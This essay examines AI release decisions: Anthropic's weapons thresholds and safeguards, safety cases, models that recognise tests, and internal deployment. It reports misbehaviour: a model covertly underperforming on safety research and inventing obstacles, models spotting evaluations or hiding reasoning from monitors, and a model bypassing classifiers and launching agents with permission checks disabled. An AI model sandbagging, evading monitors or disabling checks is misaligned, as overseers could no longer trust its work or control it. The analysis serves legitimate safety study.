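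The second aim was to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A thief with the weights could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Engineers only need to know the size of the weights file to set this limit. If, to use invented figures, the file were 2,000 gigabytes and the limit were one gigabyte an hour, copying it out would take about 83 days, during which somebody might notice.

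Anthropic said it acted early because this let it refine the protections before it needed them, and because its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. It also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Under Wood and Rebera's condition, Anthropic would normally have waited until it understood the model better. Instead, it went ahead and used stronger safeguards to make up for what it didn't know. That is reasonable if the safeguards would prevent the harm whether or not the model has the dangerous ability. But it doesn't protect against dangers that the framework doesn't name, and Anthropic said that these measures did not address problems unrelated to such weapons.

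The company also had to rule out a need for the next level of protections, and it said it had. It did not propose to apply those protections, so it could not rely on extra safeguards to make up for what it did not know.

### November 2026: one model, two releases

By 2026 Anthropic considered some of its models too dangerous to offer to everyone without restrictions. That spring it gave only a handful of organisations access to its first Mythos model because, it said, no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

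The current pair follows the same plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations that defend computer systems or do biomedical research can apply for it.

When the safeguards flag a question to Fable, a less capable model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most of the company's applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. By default, the company also keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

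On some tasks, the safeguards lower performance only slightly for ordinary users. On one test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards activate. But if a hospital builds on Fable and some patients' questions trigger the biology filter, a different model may answer them, and the error rate the hospital measured for Fable won't apply to those answers. The hospital should record which model gave each answer and count each model's errors separately.

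Splitting the release between approved users and the public helps to limit misuse, because that danger depends on who is using the model. It does much less about misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developers intend. When Anthropic released version 5, it expected Fable and Mythos to be similarly aligned because they shared a model. An approved laboratory and a member of the public would therefore get the same flaws.

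Governments, as well as companies, sometimes control access to a model. According to Anthropic's announcements, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and the company restored it to a set of American organisations after the US government approved.

### Judging the next threshold

The split release deals with abilities the model is known to have. Anthropic must also decide whether a new model has reached the next threshold. It now uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that version 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

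For version 5.2, the evidence included a trial in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests:

- Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
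- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.
- No team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was.

Anthropic decided that this fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he complains that such decisions are "ultimately a function of vibes", because nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed the decision. He also thinks Anthropic should have treated a different threshold, for automating AI research, as met. He cites an estimate by the research group METR that AI was speeding up such research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3.

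His complaint about the missing pass mark is fair. Doctronic's contract in Utah has the same weakness, but the stakes here are much higher. A company can set a bad pass mark, and a single number would miss a lot, but without one the company can keep concluding that each new model is only slightly better than the last.

Anthropic also seems to treat uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. In 2025 doubt was enough for it to adopt stronger safeguards. In 2026 it had some doubt about CB-2 but kept its existing biological safeguards. Anthropic could reply that in 2025 it had not reached a conclusion, whereas in 2026 it had reached one and admitted it might be wrong, but that distinction is not sharp, and Anthropic itself decides where to draw it.

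### How other frameworks count uncertainty

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses critical capability levels. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most advanced models.

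| | When stronger measures apply | How doubt counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model reaches a capability threshold | Failing to show that a model is well below the threshold counts as reaching it |
| OpenAI | Before release at High; during development as well at Critical | The company may treat a model as High without definitive evidence |
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | A lower "alert threshold" gives warning before a model gets there |
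| EU code | The developer finds that a risk is not acceptable | The developer must add a safety margin |

In July 2025, OpenAI chose to treat ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made much the same decision two months earlier.

The EU code is the most explicit about the sources of uncertainty. Its safety margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't specify how big the margin should be. Google DeepMind's alert threshold has the advantage that a company can set it before testing begins. But it only helps if models improve gradually between tests, because a sudden jump would carry a model past both the alert threshold and the one it is meant to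 warn of.

None of these rules sets a probability of catastrophe at which a developer must stop. They favor caution, but the developer still judges how much is needed.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm if someone deploys it in a particular setting. It is meant to explain why a release would be safe, which a list of test results doesn't do. Six British industries already used safety cases when Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in 2024.

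In the method Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer first describes everything it wants to deploy, including the models, other software and human reviewers. It lists the outcomes it has to prevent and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the weights. Then it divides the system into parts and argues that they could not cause any of those outcomes, either alone or together. The method is based on frameworks like failure mode and effects analysis, but it starts with catastrophes and works back to what could cause them.

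They distinguish four kinds of argument, and expect developers to rely more on the later ones as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains something close to each. It uses eight numbered claims to argue that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment.

| Argument | What the developer claims | Closest part of Anthropic's report |
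|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |
| Control | It could not do so given the measures around it | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended | Severe misalignment that runs through all a model's behaviour, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely |
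| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe | Claude reviewed the assessment, although none of the eight claims rests on its approval |

Setting out claims this way helps a critic, who can say which one is weak. But most of the claims use words such as "unlikely" for probabilities, and readers may take those words very differently. Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. One reader might take this to mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. That gives 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%, which is eight times the 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' example. Another might read the same words as 0.5% and 20%, which comes to exactly 0.1%. (Both are upper limits, since a misaligned model might never attempt anything catastrophic.)

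Testing and monitoring may fail together. A model that could hide its aims during testing might use the same ability to evade the monitors, so the chance that the safeguards fail should be estimated for such a model, not an average one.

Google DeepMind also uses safety cases. In September 2025 it extended its safety case reviews to cover large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, as well as public launches. Both companies write the safety cases for their own models. Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators or other evaluators to also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. They also wanted auditors to keep checking the safety case after release and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

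In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity tests. It then released two more versions. A "low" risk may well be acceptable, but without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell how many more increases would stop a release.

### Models that recognise a test

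The case for trusting a model depends on tests of its behaviour, which lose much of their value if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for chance.

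Those models are now old. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so for Mythos 5.2 Anthropic looked at the network's internal activity as well. An investigator with interpretability tools went through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

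The post's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. This matters a great deal because a model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may act recklessly, believing that nothing is at stake.

Suppose auditors find misconduct in 1% of all transcripts, and the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. All the misconduct then comes from the 57% of transcripts where it didn't recognise a test, so the rate there is 1/0.57, or about 1.8%. This correction is modest, but it assumes that the scenarios the model failed to recognise are typical. If the dangerous scenarios are the easiest to recognise, perhaps because they look contrived, the audit may contain hardly any evidence about how the model would act in a real dangerous situation.

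More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. The deployer would have to make tests that look like real work, or monitor the model during real work, when it is less likely to treat its input as a test.

### Covert underperformance

A model can also perform below its ability. In November, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) described this behavior in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

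The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Instead of refusing, Astra handed in worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

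Anyone who had seen only the 10% would have concluded that the model was bad at these tasks. This is a problem for inability arguments, which treat failure on a test as a sign that the model can't do something. Clymer and colleagues proposed training a copy of the model on the task, with human examples if necessary, to see whether it still failed. That should work better than just asking the model to do the task, though they also required developers to show that such training reliably brings out what a model can do.

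Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also weakens other evidence. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring had found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI's experience suggests that monitors can miss much of it. If developers use a model to help with safety research, poor work may leave them with worse tests for the next model.

OpenAI found the gap by changing only the stated purpose of the work and comparing the results. A bank could test a model that reviews its loans in the same way, for instance by telling it in half the cases that the review is for the regulator. But someone must first suspect which factor affects the model's output, as with asthma in the pneumonia data.

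### What interpretability adds to a release decision

Looking inside a model becomes more valuable when its behaviour under test may be misleading. Konrad and colleagues made an exception for cases where only inspection gives a reliable signal, and a model recognising a test without saying so is a good candidate.

Interpretability can detect when a model recognizes that it is being tested, as in the audit of Mythos 5.2. Researchers can also suppress the internal patterns that represent "this is a test" and run the scenario again. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes Anthropic doing this with an earlier Mythos model. If the model behaves worse with the patterns suppressed, the original test overstated how well it behaves. This is the most direct way to get the estimate requested in the critical post.

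Both methods have limits. Researchers have to identify the internal patterns that represent test awareness, and they may find only some of them. Suppressing a pattern can also disturb other things the model is doing, which may be what changes its behaviour. Finding no problem therefore can't show that a model has no hidden aims. For now, the decision to release a model rests mostly on its behaviour, and interpretability is used to check how far the behavioural tests can be trusted. Anthropic, for example, lists its analyses of model internals under the reliability of its alignment assessment.

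Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is an easier way to look inside it, but this is becoming less dependable. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

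### The dispute over release

These worries became public in November 2026, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described the companies' internal debates. More than two dozen people familiar with those debates said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely.

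Some sources thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to restrict future models to internal use or stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

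The sources were anonymous and chose to talk to a reporter, so their comments don't show what share of staff agrees with them. But unlike most critics, they have seen the internal tests. Their account of hidden reasoning also fits what Anthropic and the UK institute have published.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing models gradually because real use teaches developers things that tests do not, and because society needs time to adapt. The safeguards on Fable are some evidence for this argument. They blocked many harmless questions at first, but after a few months of public use, version 5.1's safeguards blocked fewer of them than version 5's had at launch. Public release also attracts people who look for jailbreaks and critics who read the system cards.

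This kind of learning works for errors that are frequent and correctable. If a filter blocks a question about a school biology project, the user loses a little time and the company can adjust the filter. It works badly for catastrophes, because the first case may be the one the safeguards were supposed to prevent. It also works badly if a model is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, because one would expect that model to behave well for months too. A company also can't recover stolen weights by switching off its own service.

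The three months between the restricted Mythos model and the public Fable 5 could show staged permission working well, with a few users first, then better safeguards, then more users, or they could show a company giving in to commercial pressure. The speed alone isn't enough to tell which. Outsiders could have checked if a rule published in the spring had specified what the safeguards had to achieve before the public got access.

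### Internal use is deployment too

Keeping a model inside the company is the cautious choice when the risk is misuse by strangers, because a terrorist can't ask the model for help if only its developers can use it. Some of the people Mills describes favour a compromise in which outsiders could still benefit through narrower products, for example in science or mathematics.

Withholding a model from release may do little against misalignment. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Inside the company, a model may write the code for its successor, run experiments using a great deal of computing power and work close to the systems that are supposed to monitor it. Clymer and colleagues counted internal use as deployment for this reason, giving the automation of AI research as an example. For the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers most relevant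 here, its risk report rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, during internal use, had occasionally worked around safety classifiers and very rarely had started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish a user's task rather than pursue an aim of its own. But at that rate, a company whose agents produce ten million responses could see up to 1,000 such cases, and a single one may cause serious harm if the agent has access to something important.

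A model that is never released also gets less outside scrutiny. No customer will complain about it, and fewer independent testers will try to break it. Anthropic's report does cover some unreleased models, and the company reviews models before using them internally, so it accepts that it has to make a decision before internal use.

That decision could follow the same rules as any other staged permission. A new model might first write code only in a sealed environment, with no access to the weights, the monitoring software or the internet. It would get more access after people or separate tools had checked a stated amount of its work, and lose that access if it tried even once to turn off a permission check. These limits work only if someone is willing to enforce them while a competitor moves ahead. If the staff who spoke to Mills are right that a model can't be contained even in a test, the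 company has no safe first stage.
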